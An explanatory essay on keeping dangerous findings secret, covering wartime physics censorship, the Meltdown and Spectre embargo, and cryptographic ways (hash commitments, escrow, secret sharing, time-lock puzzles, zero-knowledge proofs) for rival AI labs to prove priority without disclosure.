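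The war had also changed people's minds. As German troops were defeating France, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". British and French groups had already stopped publishing because of the war, so Breit needed agreement only within the United States, where one editor, John Tate of the Physical Review, handled nearly all important physics papers.

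In such a small community, members could rely on knowing one another instead of on formal checks. In an interview with Weart, *Gregory Breit* (1975), Breit recalled that the government had not officially cleared the people he consulted. But he left Szilard out because of prejudice against him, and had great difficulty over the physicist Hans Bethe, whom someone senior thought unreliable.

Smyth reported that American scientists cooperated completely, although the scheme was voluntary. It also became easier to run, because most physicists soon joined some kind of war research and the number of papers that needed review fell almost to zero. Few people outside the secret work could still have beaten its scientists to publication.

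### The plutonium letters

Plutonium was one of the first important discoveries under the new arrangement. In December 1940, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues at Berkeley began bombarding uranium with deuterons, the nuclei of deuterium, to make element 94. They described their first results in a short letter to the Physical Review dated January 28, 1941. The journal recorded the letter's arrival, and one of the editors held it until after the war. A second letter followed on March 7.

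*The Plutonium Story* (Seaborg, 1981) reproduces both reports, which are cautiously worded. In January, the group reported radiation that "might be due" to element 94 but wrote that it needed more chemical experiments before it could regard this as proved. On the night of February 23, the chemists changed the substance into a different chemical state, which helped them separate it from thorium, the element it most resembled. In March, the group called the identification "extremely probable".

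The Physical Review published the January letter in April 1946, with a footnote that gave the original date of receipt and explained that the letter "was voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war" (quoted in a bibliography under Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*). Readers therefore did not have to rely on the group's word that it had held its evidence for five years. Seaborg and McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951 for their work on such elements.

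The journal's date worked like a modern trusted timestamp and was useful because it was attached to a fixed text. Forty years later, Seaborg wrote in one passage that his team had discovered plutonium in December 1940, but the letter shows that they were still unsure at the end of January 1941. If they had been free to rewrite it in 1946, they could have made their early suspicion sound certain. The date could not show that nobody else had found the element earlier, but nobody tested that limit because no rival claim appeared while the editor held the letter.

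In 1946, Szilard sent the journal's editors a shortened version of his reactor paper with new notes. According to his correspondence with Tate and Mitchell, who handled papers for the journal, they would print it only as he had first submitted it. Szilard had corrected one page a few days after submission, and in 1940 he had mailed himself a copy of the new page so that the postmark would prove its date. Tate accepted the corrected page and allowed a few notes if Szilard kept them short and dated them 1946.

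In May 1941, Seaborg and his colleagues found that slow neutrons split plutonium-239 about 1.7 times as readily as uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. They sent this result to the journal too, but withheld it from publication until 1946. It helped persuade Lawrence and others to back large-scale production, and might have had the same effect in Germany. *Out in the open* (Ball, 2004) suggests that the secrecy about plutonium may have been excessive, since anyone who had read about neptunium could guess the next element, but that guess would not have revealed how readily plutonium splits.

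The arrangement was weakest at the end, because nobody had settled who would decide when the secrecy was over. In March 1946, Tate sent withheld letters and articles forward for publication. In a letter that APS News (2024) reproduces, he warned the president of the American Physical Society that they might attract publicity and criticism. Szilard thought authors should not have to judge what was safe for national security, and suggested that Tate ask Richard Tolman, whose committee had recommended what should stay secret. Tate replied that Tolman had declined to make that judgment for other papers and had advised sending them to an Army officer. Szilard had kept silent voluntarily in 1940, but he now needed permission to publish, and by August the Army had asked him not to do so for the time being.

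### Flyorov notices the silence

The physicists did not hide the fact that they were withholding results. The national academy publicly announced its voluntary censorship. During the war, TIME reported that the Physical Review had gone from two issues a month to one because so little new research was free of secrecy.

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, got hold of recent foreign journals in 1942 and saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. American physicists had also not responded to his own discovery, made with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet project, said this lack of response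 helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb was under way. The bookseller Ptak quotes his remark from a book by Herbert York.

Soviet experts had been much less worried a year earlier. In *Conclusion of the Radium Institute of the Academy of Sciences on UIPhT* (1941), a secret reply to military officials, the institute called practical use of fission energy "a more or less distant prospect". Flyorov's inference was one reason to reconsider. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, Stalin started a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 after intelligence reports about the Anglo-American work and urging from his scientists.

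Breit's committee could have made the silence less obvious by encouraging physicists to keep publishing harmless work on fission. But the physicists who could have written such papers were busy with the war, and a careful reader might still have noticed that the best-known names were missing. The lack of fission papers suggested to Flyorov that an American project existed, but he could not learn from it that carbon would work in a reactor or how readily plutonium would split.

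## Meltdown and Spectre: an embargo among competing technology companies

In 2017, a group of competing technology companies kept secret flaws in most modern processors that could let attackers steal passwords and encryption keys. The companies planned to announce the flaws on January 9, 2018, whereas the American physicists who withheld papers in 1940 had not agreed who would end their secrecy, or when. Outsiders worked out enough about the flaws to force the announcement six days early.

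### How the flaws work

A processor computes much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. To avoid waiting, it predicts what a program will do next and starts on that work, a technique called speculative execution. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small, fast memory inside the chip.

Suppose an attacker's program gets the processor to read one secret bit speculatively, then fetch item A if the bit is 0 or item B if it is 1. The processor discards the bit, but the fetched item stays in the cache. The program then requests both items and times the responses. The item that arrives faster reveals the bit, and the program can repeat the process for the next bit.

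Horn, a researcher at Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, used this method to read about 2,000 bytes per second from the protected memory of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system (Horn 2018). At that speed, an attacker who has located a 32-byte encryption key can copy it in less than a fiftieth of a second. In another of his attacks, a program inside a virtual computer read the memory of the physical machine it was running on. Cloud companies rent out virtual computers on shared machines, so one customer might have been able to spy on the others.

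The researchers who found the flaws named them Meltdown and Spectre. Meltdown lets a program read protected memory directly because the processor checks permission too late, while Spectre lets a program trick another program into exposing its own data. Meltdown mostly affected Intel chips, but the researchers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, reports that they confirmed Spectre on Intel, AMD and Arm chips. The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018) called the problem a design-level flaw that only a redesign could fix perfectly.

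No company could protect users alone. Chipmakers could update the microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor, but Microsoft, Apple and the Linux developers also had to change their operating systems. If Microsoft had explained its fix in September, it would have shown criminals how to attack Linux servers that had no fix yet. AMD could have embarrassed Intel by describing Meltdown, but that would have drawn attention to speculative execution, and AMD's own chips were vulnerable to Spectre.

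### The 90-day deadline

*Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) describes the usual steps of coordinated vulnerability disclosure for a Senate committee. Manion worked at CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated disclosures for three decades. A researcher reports a flaw to the vendor, the company that makes the product, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. The vendor then confirms the flaw, judges its severity and tests a fix before publication. Manion considered this largely a solved problem when it involves one researcher and one vendor, but unsolved when it involves many vendors.

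Project Zero normally gave vendors 90 days before it published a flaw. Without a deadline, a vendor may put off an expensive repair, since users cannot complain about a flaw they have not heard of. But if the deadline passes before the vendor fixes the flaw, publication may help attackers more than users.

Horn reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on June 1, 2017, so the 90 days would have ended on August 30. Google extended the deadline twice, first to January 3 and then to January 9, according to AMD's letter to Congress, as summarised in *Intel didn't tell US govt about Meltdown, Spectre until they went public* (Nellis, 2018). SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that the companies described both the flaws and the fixes as complex. January 9 was also the day of Microsoft's monthly updates. By then the vendors would have had 222 days, about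 two and a half times the usual period.

The deadline still put some pressure on the vendors after the extensions, because Google could publish if they stopped making progress. Intel also wrote the January 9 date into contracts. Intel (2018) told Congress that it gave customers information about the fixes only if they agreed to keep it confidential until then.

### Who knew, and when

Horn let the three chipmakers decide who else needed to know and asked them not to share information unnecessarily. The chipmakers informed Amazon, Microsoft and Apple, according to SC Media's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal* (2018). Arm, which licenses designs instead of making chips, treated its customers differently depending on what they could do about the flaws. *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018) explains that customers who design their own processors on Arm's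 architecture had to investigate for themselves, so Arm told them early. Customers who use its finished designs had to wait for Arm's fixes.

Google's own incident response team learned of the flaws late because of a mistake. Project Zero had not told the rest of Google, because it did not want to give its employer an advantage over other companies. Horn mentioned this in his email, but the chipmakers missed it and assumed that Google already knew, according to TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018). With a shared list of everyone who knew, the companies would have found the mistake within days.

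| Date | Who learned of the flaws | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm | Horn |
| By about June 11 | Arm's customers who design their own processors | Kim |
| Mid-July | Google's incident response team | TechTarget |
| Several weeks before disclosure | Some antivirus companies, from Microsoft | Nellis |
| January 2018 | Arm's customers who use its finished designs | Kim |
| January 3, 2018 | CERT/CC and US-CERT, the federal government's cyber emergency team | Intel |

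### How outsiders worked it out

Microsoft could prepare its fix in private, but Linux developers work in public, where anyone can read their code and most of their discussions. In late October they began posting patches that separated the kernel's memory from that of ordinary programs. They could explain the patches without revealing Meltdown, because the change also stopped a known, less serious attack that reveals where the kernel keeps its data.

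That explanation did not account for the hurry. On December 20, Corbet (2017) wrote in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that developers would normally debate such a fundamental change for years, especially one that slowed computers by about 5 percent. Instead, they had merged the first parts at a stage when they usually accept only important fixes, and Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, expected to add the change to older versions too. Corbet concluded that the change looked like "a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

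Linux initially treated every chip of the type that Intel and AMD make as insecure, so the fix would have slowed AMD customers' computers unnecessarily. On December 26, an AMD engineer asked the developers to exempt his company's chips. He explained in the public message, Lendacky's *[PATCH] x86/cpu, x86/pti* (2017), that AMD processors did not allow programs to reach protected memory, "including speculative references". Hansen (2017), an Intel engineer, replied that this was "a rather wide class of issues" and that he would rather not state in the code that one vendor would never be affected.

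Lendacky was right about Meltdown and had a fair reason to request the exemption, but he could have done so without mentioning speculation. Readers would then have learned only that AMD's chips were different. Chris Williams of The Register, a technology news site, told The Verge that the email "was the trigger" for realising how serious the flaw was. On January 2, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) put the clues together. It noted the redacted comments in the Linux code, much as Flyorov had noticed the missing physics papers in 1942.

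The next morning, a researcher known as brainsmoke, who was not bound by the embargo, used the rumours as a guide to reproduce the attack and posted a screenshot. Google lifted the embargo that afternoon. Williams defended his article, saying that anyone clever enough to exploit the flaw could probably have found it without The Register. Brainsmoke clearly had the skill and had presented related research in December, but he succeeded only after the article appeared, so the article may have saved him time.

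### Credit for several finders

Horn's announcement named ten other researchers who had reported the flaws before they became public. Dark Reading (2018) listed their institutions, which included Graz University of Technology in Austria, the German company Cyberus Technology and the University of Adelaide. The four who worked at Graz finished a working attack on December 3 and emailed Intel at once. Nine days later, they learned that Intel already knew and were given the date when they could publish.

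Paul Kocher, one of Spectre's discoverers, called the nearly simultaneous discoveries "a crazy coincidence", according to Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*. But the teams were reading much of the same research, which makes the coincidence less surprising. In June, the Graz group had published a defence against a related attack, and that defence became the basis of the later Linux patches. In July, the researcher Anders Fogh published a post describing his unsuccessful attempt to read kernel memory through speculative execution. The post showed others where to look, and Horn begins his explanation of Meltdown by telling people to read it.

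Horn was also careful about his own priority, noting in a footnote that his June 1 report did not cover Meltdown because his team had thought it unlikely to work. They tested and reported it later, but before Fogh's post of July 28. Project Zero had therefore tested and reported Meltdown at least four months before the Graz team finished its attack.

The teams published their research on the same day and linked to each other's work. They could share credit more easily than Buckmaster and OpenAI could in 2026, because each team had reported to the vendors before publishing, and the vendors' records could help settle a dispute over dates. Also, nobody could gain much by publishing a day early. Brainsmoke was the first to show publicly that the attack worked, but he is not on Horn's list, which covers people who had reported the flaws privately.

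### The replies to Congress

In January 2018, leaders of a House committee asked seven companies why they had left hospitals, manufacturers and energy companies out of the embargo, according to Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018). DigitalOcean, a cloud company much smaller than Amazon, also objected to the embargo, and the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, had no patches ready, according to Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry*.

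None of the seven companies had told US-CERT or CERT/CC about the flaws in advance. Google's parent company, Alphabet, replied that it left that decision to the chipmakers, as it usually did. AMD pointed out that reporting such flaws was voluntary. Intel said that nobody appeared to have exploited them and that it had planned to brief governments before January 9. Each reply is defensible, but together they show that nobody was responsible for warning the government.

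Intel's point about exploitation is weak, because Kim testified that Arm had no way to detect whether anyone had used the flaws. Intel argued more convincingly that a hospital or power company could not have helped develop a fix, and that each additional recipient made a leak more likely. It also thought the risk to industrial control systems was low, since most do not run unfamiliar programs. Manion partly agreed, and advised operators of such systems not to install the updates without significant testing. But testing takes time, which is a reason to warn operators before publication.

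CERT/CC also needed time to prepare its advice. In its first public alert, it listed replacing the processor as the only solution, which was technically true but alarmed people who managed thousands of computers. A few days later, its analysts advised installing patches instead. One of them, Will Dormann, told The Verge that they could have written a more accurate document if they had known earlier.

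Senators were angrier that some foreign companies had known before the US government. At a July hearing, the committee's chairman, John Thune, said Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers had received advance notice, and that IBM was the only company to report contacting the US government before January 3, according to MeriTalk (2018). Thune accepted that telling Huawei was "perhaps necessary", since it sells equipment containing the chips. But a company that tells large customers first may end up informing a foreign government before its own.

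Vendors also have reasons to be wary of governments, which may want to exploit a flaw before anyone repairs it. A company that tells the US government must also decide whether to tell the British, Japanese and Chinese governments. Microsoft already had a programme that warned qualified governments five days before publication. As Manion noted, that warning would have come too late for Meltdown and Spectre, because the secret came out six days early.

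The criticism had some effect. When researchers found another variant later in 2018, Arm briefed the US Department of Homeland Security in advance and gave the affected users of its finished designs about a month's notice.

### Did the secret last, and were the fixes ready?

The companies kept the details secret for 216 of the planned 222 days, but there were earlier signs that they were hiding something. Manion dated the first public clues to November, and careful readers of Linux code knew by December 20 that something serious was wrong. Manion thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case this large.

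The fixes were less successful. Digital Guardian reported that Microsoft had updates ready for 41 of 45 versions of Windows, and the large cloud companies protected many of the most exposed users at once. But Manion listed serious faults. Intel's microcode made some computers unstable, and a Windows update stopped some AMD machines from starting. The worst fault was in an early Meltdown patch for Windows 7 and Server 2008, which let any user read kernel memory and take complete control of the computer.

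An extra six days would have helped the companies still testing, but probably would not have prevented all these faults, since the largest vendors had already had months. More testers might have found more of the faults. The Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) quotes a letter in which Thune and his House counterpart, Greg Walden, similarly wrote that failing to give timely notice to companies that need to test patches extensively could significantly increase the risks.

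Telling more companies makes a leak more likely, but telling them later adds less risk. In an invented example, each company that knows the secret has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others. If 20 companies know for seven months, the chance that none of them leaks it is about 50 percent. If 60 know from the start, the chance falls to about 12 percent. If the other 40 are told only for the last month, it is about 41 percent, so they can help with testing while adding relatively little risk of a leak.

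Keeping the group small did not prevent the leak, because the decisive clue came from an engineer at one of the first three companies that Google told. CERT/CC would have been a fairly safe addition, because in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations it had warned. On balance, the long delay was justified because it protected the shared cloud machines where the danger was greatest, but the companies should have told CERT/CC, smaller cloud companies and FreeBSD at least a few weeks before publication.

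### Why it mattered that a few vendors could fix the flaws

The embargo could have a realistic end date because a few companies controlled most of the fixes. They could estimate when their patches would be ready, then send them to millions of computers automatically. Cloud companies could update and restart their own machines without waiting for customers to act. Breaking the embargo would have put a vendor's own customers at risk, so each vendor had a strong reason to wait even without a contract.

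Software patches also made it reasonable for the companies to publish long before the flaws were completely gone. Manion wrote that fully resolving most of the flaws would require newly designed processors, and Intel planned to introduce design changes later in 2018. Many people keep a computer for years, so an embargo that lasted until they had all bought new ones would have been unworkable.

No comparable patch from a few vendors can fix the elliptic-curve weakness of 2026, because thousands of organisations have to replace the old cryptography in their own systems. But their repairs may reveal less. The Linux developers' hurry was suspicious because the lesser attack did not seem to justify it. A bank that hurries to adopt post-quantum cryptography can cite quantum computers and a public government warning as its reasons.

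## Dated commitments, escrow and proof without disclosure

The American physicists who withheld papers during the Second World War could later prove when they had submitted them because a journal had recorded when each manuscript arrived. Rival AI developers have no journal that does this for them, but a lab can create evidence of a date in other ways, some of which also let it show that a finding is real while keeping the method secret.

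### Sealed envelopes in Paris

Since 1735, the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed envelopes from people who want credit for a discovery but are not ready to publish it. The Academy seals the envelope with wax in front of the depositor, gives it a serial number and stores it, as Improbable Research's *Science in sealed envelopes, for priority or posterity’s sake, in France* (2017) explains. By 1983 it had received more than 16,000 envelopes, according to Pour la Science's *Innovations et secrets, les « plis cachetés » de l’Académie des sciences*, and engineers and doctors were more common among the depositors than the Academy's own members. Archivists still handle about 50 deposits a year, according to The Connexion's *France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*.

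Under the Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), depositing a sealed envelope gives a definite date to the discoveries it is supposed to contain, but does not replace a patent. The Academy does not vouch for the contents. Depositors can have their envelope opened or take it back. Otherwise the Academy opens it after at least 100 years and may destroy whatever it thinks fit.

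An AI lab would find two faults with this arrangement. A thief who got into the archive would have the whole method, and a depositor who lodged ten competing theories could withdraw the nine wrong ones and reveal only the tenth. A hash commitment removes the risk of theft from an archive, but selective disclosure needs a separate remedy.

### How a hash commitment works

A hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different code. A lab can use this to fix a document without showing it to anyone:

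1. The lab writes the document, m, and chooses a long random value, r.
2. It joins the two end to end, computes c = H(r || m), and publishes c.
3. Later it reveals r and m. Anyone can compute H(r || m) and check that the result is c.

The commitment should be hiding, meaning that nobody can learn anything useful about m from c. This is the purpose of r. If r was 256 bits long, Debono could not have guessed the title of Anthropic's lattice paper in November, because r alone would have had 2²⁵⁶ possible values.

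The commitment should also be binding, meaning that the lab cannot later open c as a different document. To cheat, it would need two inputs with the same code, and finding such a pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts for a sound hash function with a 256-bit code. The length of r must also be fixed in advance. Otherwise, a lab that hashed "4812 keys" could claim either that r was 48 and the document read "12 keys", or that r was 481 and the document read "2 keys".

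### From October to March

Suppose Lab A finds a weakness in an encryption method and finishes a 40-page report on October 14. It hashes the report together with a secret random value, r, to produce a commitment, c. If Lab A uses the common hash function SHA-256, c is 64 characters long. Lab A sends c to two timestamping services, and each adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it as a receipt. Neither service sees the report. Lab A locks away the report, r and the receipts, and tells nobody.

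In January, Lab B announces the same weakness. On March 1, when the embargo ends, Lab A publishes its report with r and both receipts. Readers compute the hash, see that it matches c, and check the signatures on the receipts. They now know that the report existed by October 14, without having to trust Lab A.

The outside services matter because a lab can put any date it likes on its own website. Since May 2026, Anthropic has run a public ledger of hashes for software flaws that its models have found. The commitment dates come from the company's own records, and Anthropic (2026) warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. There is no sign that Anthropic has misused this, but in a dispute with a rival, only the date on which outsiders first saw the hash would be strong evidence.

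Many timestamping services sign their receipts with RSA or elliptic curves, so a lab that had discovered how to break those signatures might be able to forge a receipt with an earlier date. A printed newspaper notice containing the commitment c would be more convincing, because thousands of people would hold copies that the lab could not alter.

Small practical errors can also spoil the evidence. If an employee opens the report and saves it in a new format, its hash changes. In March 2026, Google published hashes of two secret designs, computed from the data in the form its program used. It replaced them in April because it had decided to hash the files directly. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the designs had not changed and that the old hashes still work with the earlier software. But outsiders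 who cannot see the designs have to take it on trust that they are unchanged.

### What the date proves

The timestamped commitment proves that somebody had this exact document by October 14, but not that the document is correct. When Anthropic published hashes for unrepaired software flaws in April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that until the company opened the files, "they could be empty".

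A dated commitment also does not prove who wrote the document or when the lab made the discovery. An employee could copy a rival's draft in the afternoon and commit to it that evening, and Lab A may have known about the weakness since July. In the September dispute over Navier–Stokes, a timestamp could not have settled whether Alpöge and Buckmaster's work had helped OpenAI.

Commitments can provide some evidence of independent discovery if labs make them early enough. If two labs suspect that they have the same finding and want to discuss it, each can timestamp its full report and send the other the report's commitment code before their first call. If the reports later turn out to describe the same weakness, neither lab can have taken it from the call. One might still have heard a rumour before it committed, so this works best for labs that commit to every serious finding as soon as they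 write it down.

### Committing to many guesses

A lab that has found nothing could still abuse dated commitments. It could write 50 one-line claims, each stating that a different encryption method has a serious flaw, and timestamp a commitment to each. If somebody later publishes a flaw in one of those methods, the lab could open the matching commitment and say it already knew. The commitment would pass every check, and nobody would see the other 49 claims.

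The simplest remedy is to give no credit for a bare claim. A lab can easily guess which method is weak, but it can't guess a working attack, so it should have to open a document that contains the attack. Predictions and short claims need a numbered public register, and only entries in the register should count. Each lab must eventually open all its entries, including the embarrassing ones, so readers can see whether it was right on its only attempt or on one of 50.

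Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026), and entries that it withdraws or marks as duplicates stay visible. The ledger had 7,349 entries by November 2. But an entry withdrawn before its finding is public shows only the hash and the date of commitment, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a false alarm, a bug that others already knew about, or a report that someone edited and recommitted. Garrity (2026), of the security firm VulnCheck, counted 245 withdrawn entries among the 2,736 on the ledger in late August (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

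The ledger also does not list a random value among the details that Anthropic hashes, so those details stay secret only if nobody guesses the technical description word for word. That is probably safe for a long report, but adding a random value would take almost no effort.

### A hash does not force anyone to publish

A lab can commit to a document and never reveal it, so a disclosure commitment also needs a promise to reveal the document by a certain date. In April, Anthropic published 15 hashes and promised to replace each with the underlying document no later than 90 plus 45 days after reporting the flaw to whoever could repair it.

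Outsiders can tell when such a promise falls due. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reports that in June, ten findings in the ledger had passed the 90-day mark without Anthropic revealing them, and 168 more would reach it within a month. Anthropic may not have broken its promise, because its policy allows a 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, lets Anthropic change deadlines in extenuating circumstances, and generally adds a 45-day wait after a repair. But a promise with this many exceptions is hard to enforce, even by public criticism, so a rival that is staying silent in return would want a fixed final date.

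By late August, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in bulk. Garrity found that the ledger's reveal dates were not the days the public could first read the findings. He also found 18 flaws that had been repaired before Anthropic reported them. Some maintainers may have already known about a flaw or heard about it from another finder. An early hash would help Anthropic show that it had known about a flaw first, but an early report would have made the software's users safer.

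### Escrow

A lab using escrow gives its document to a custodian, who releases it when an agreed condition occurs. The lab then has less control over whether the document is published. This makes its promise of later disclosure more believable, because it cannot break the promise by doing nothing.

The package should contain everything a specialist needs to check the finding: the full method, any code, and the r from the hash commitment, which lets readers confirm that nobody has changed the document. An independent expert has to read the package before the lab seals it. Otherwise the custodian may hold an empty file for three years, and nobody outside the lab would find out until its release.

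The conditions for release are harder to write. A fixed date such as March 1 is easy to apply, but the repairs may not be finished by then. A condition such as "when most banks have changed their encryption" is closer to what the public needs, but a custodian cannot measure whether it has been met. If release requires both labs to agree, either can block it forever. A workable contract might set a date, allow one extension if both labs and an outside reviewer sign for it, and permit earlier release if somebody else publishes the method or attackers start using it. It could also send the document to the makers of the affected products a few months before its public release.

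A custodian takes on serious liability. If it misreads a condition and publishes a month early, the losses could be far larger than its assets. If it publishes late, people may blame it for thefts that a warning would have prevented. It will want the labs to cover its losses, and it will prefer conditions that require no judgment. It must also decide how to respond to a court order or subpoena, since an investigator may find it easier to approach the custodian than the lab.

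The strongest objection to escrow is the risk of theft. An unpublished way to break common encryption would be very valuable to an intelligence agency, and a law firm's safe is easier to steal from than a lab that has just tightened its security. The lab can reduce this risk by encrypting the document and dividing the key among several custodians.

### Dividing a key among three custodians

The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a way to divide a secret number so that any two of three people can recover it, while one alone learns nothing. It works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

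Suppose the key is 12. A real key would be a number with dozens of digits, but the method is the same. Choose a prime larger than the key, say 17, and do all arithmetic as if on a clock with 17 hours, keeping only the remainder after division by 17. Then pick a random slope, say 9. The line is 12 + 9x, and each custodian gets the value at one point:

| Custodian | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
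| 1 | 12 + 9 = 21 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 13 |
| 3 | 12 + 27 = 39 | 5 |

If custodians 1 and 2 meet, the line rises from 4 to 13 in one step, so its slope is 9. They step back once from custodian 1 and get 4 − 9 = −5, which is 12 on the clock. If custodians 1 and 3 meet, the line rises by 1 over two steps, so twice the slope must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Only 9 works, because 2 × 9 = 18 = 17 + 1, so they also get 12.

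Without another share, Custodian 1 knows only that the line passes through 4. The key could be 0 with a slope of 4, or 1 with a slope of 3, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each key fits exactly one slope, and the lab chose the slope at random, so Custodian 1 learns nothing about the key from the share.

Splitting the key into three shares held by separate custodians, with any two shares enough to open the file, protects against both theft and loss. In a hypothetical case, each custodian has a 2 percent chance of being successfully burgled before the release date, independently of the others. A thief would then have a 2 percent chance of getting a key held by a single custodian, but only about a 0.12 percent chance of getting two of the three shares. If one custodian goes bankrupt or loses its share in a fire, the other two can still open the file.

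The burglaries would not be independent if all three custodians used the same software or were in the same city. A government could also order two custodians in its territory to hand over their shares. Two rivals might therefore choose custodians in three countries, though they would have to follow three sets of laws.

### Time-lock puzzles

A lab that trusts no custodian could lock its document behind a calculation that takes years. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed such a puzzle in 1996, and *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (Rivest, 2019) explains the design. The creator publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and a number of steps, t. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n. The final number unlocks the message. Each squaring needs the previous result, so adding computers does not speed up the calculation.

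The creator can skip the repeated squaring by using the primes. If n = 7 × 11 = 77 and t = 10, a solver starting from 2 squares ten times modulo 77 and gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator computes (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the same answer from 2⁴ = 16.

In April 1999, Rivest set a puzzle called LCS35 for a celebration at MIT. It required about 80 trillion squarings, which he expected to take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer in Belgium, solved it on April 15, 2019, some 15 years early, after running an ordinary desktop processor for a little over three years. A second team, with a specialised chip and a better squaring method, finished on May 10 after two months. Rivest said that the puzzle still required as many squarings, but that the resources needed for each had fallen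 much more than he predicted, according to *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* (2019), from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

A time-lock puzzle therefore sets the amount of work needed to open a document rather than the date it opens. The second team was about 20 times faster than Fabrot, so a puzzle meant to hold an ordinary computer for four years might hold a well-equipped rival for less than three months. If nobody works on the puzzle, the document stays locked. The creator also cannot postpone the opening when repairs run late. Rivest has since issued a replacement puzzle that should take at least 15 years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

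This lock would also be a poor place to keep a new way of breaking RSA, because anyone who can factor n can use the creator's shortcut. It might suit a minor finding whose early release would do little harm, but nobody should rely on it to protect banks until a particular date.

### Challenges and supervised tests

The devices described so far keep a document safe and establish its date, but they give the public no reason to believe its contents. A lab may need to be believed while the contents are still secret, for example to persuade hospitals that an expensive upgrade is urgent.

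A lab can prove that it has a capability without disclosing how it works by solving a problem that others have set. Suppose a lab states that it can break a certain elliptic-curve cryptosystem. An outsider creates a new public key and destroys the matching private key so that nobody knows it. If the lab publishes the private key a week later, anyone can quickly check that it matches the public key, and the answer reveals almost nothing about how the lab found it.

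The key must be large enough that breaking it would be evidence of a new method. The best publicly known general attacks need about 2 to the power n/2 steps for a key of n bits. A 112-bit key would take around 2⁵⁶ steps, which a determined group can manage with existing methods, so breaking one would prove little. Breaking a 192-bit key, which would take those attacks around 2⁹⁶ steps, would be hard to explain without a new method. But it would not prove that the lab can break the 256-bit keys people use in practice.

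Solving a public challenge keeps the method secret only when the answer, like a key, doesn't reveal how it was found. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open competition to design the quantum circuit that uses the fewest resources for one step of an attack on the elliptic curve used by Bitcoin. Entrants submit the circuit itself, so whoever judges an entry sees how it works. Solving a public challenge also reveals to everyone that a result exists, so competitors will start looking for it.

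A supervised test avoids this. Outside observers bring 20 fresh keys to the lab, watch the lab work on an isolated machine, and leave with 20 answers and a signed note of the time it took. They learn that the ability is real and roughly how much computation it requires. The public has to trust them, as it had to trust the cryptographers who saw Anthropic's lattice results early, but the finding can stay confidential.

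Observers could also gather some evidence about independent discovery by asking the lab to rerun the same model offline from its original instructions. If the model found the weakness again, that would show that the lab could have made the discovery alone, though not that it did.

### Google's zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof can convince people that a statement is true without an observer present. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates the idea with a program that adds two private numbers and prints 5. Software produces a proof that the program ran correctly and printed 5. Anyone can check the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

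On March 31, 2026, researchers at Google Quantum AI used such a proof to announce a quantum attack on elliptic curves that needs fewer computing resources than earlier ones. Craig Gidney had found the improvement about a year earlier and meant to publish it as usual, but he wrote in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he met "pushback on the wisdom of publishing". Babbush and Neven write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) that Google consulted the US government and withheld the design. Google still wanted people to believe its estimate of the resources needed, because false alarms about cryptocurrencies can also do damage.

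The attack repeats one operation many times, adding two points on the curve. Babbush and colleagues proved that they had a circuit for that operation with a stated hash and these limits:

| | Version with fewer qubits | Version with fewer gates |
|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits (error-corrected units of quantum memory) | 1,175 | 1,425 |
| Toffoli gates (the costly operations) | 2.7 million | 2.1 million |
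| All operations | 17 million | 17 million |
| Test inputs answered correctly | 9,024 | 9,024 |

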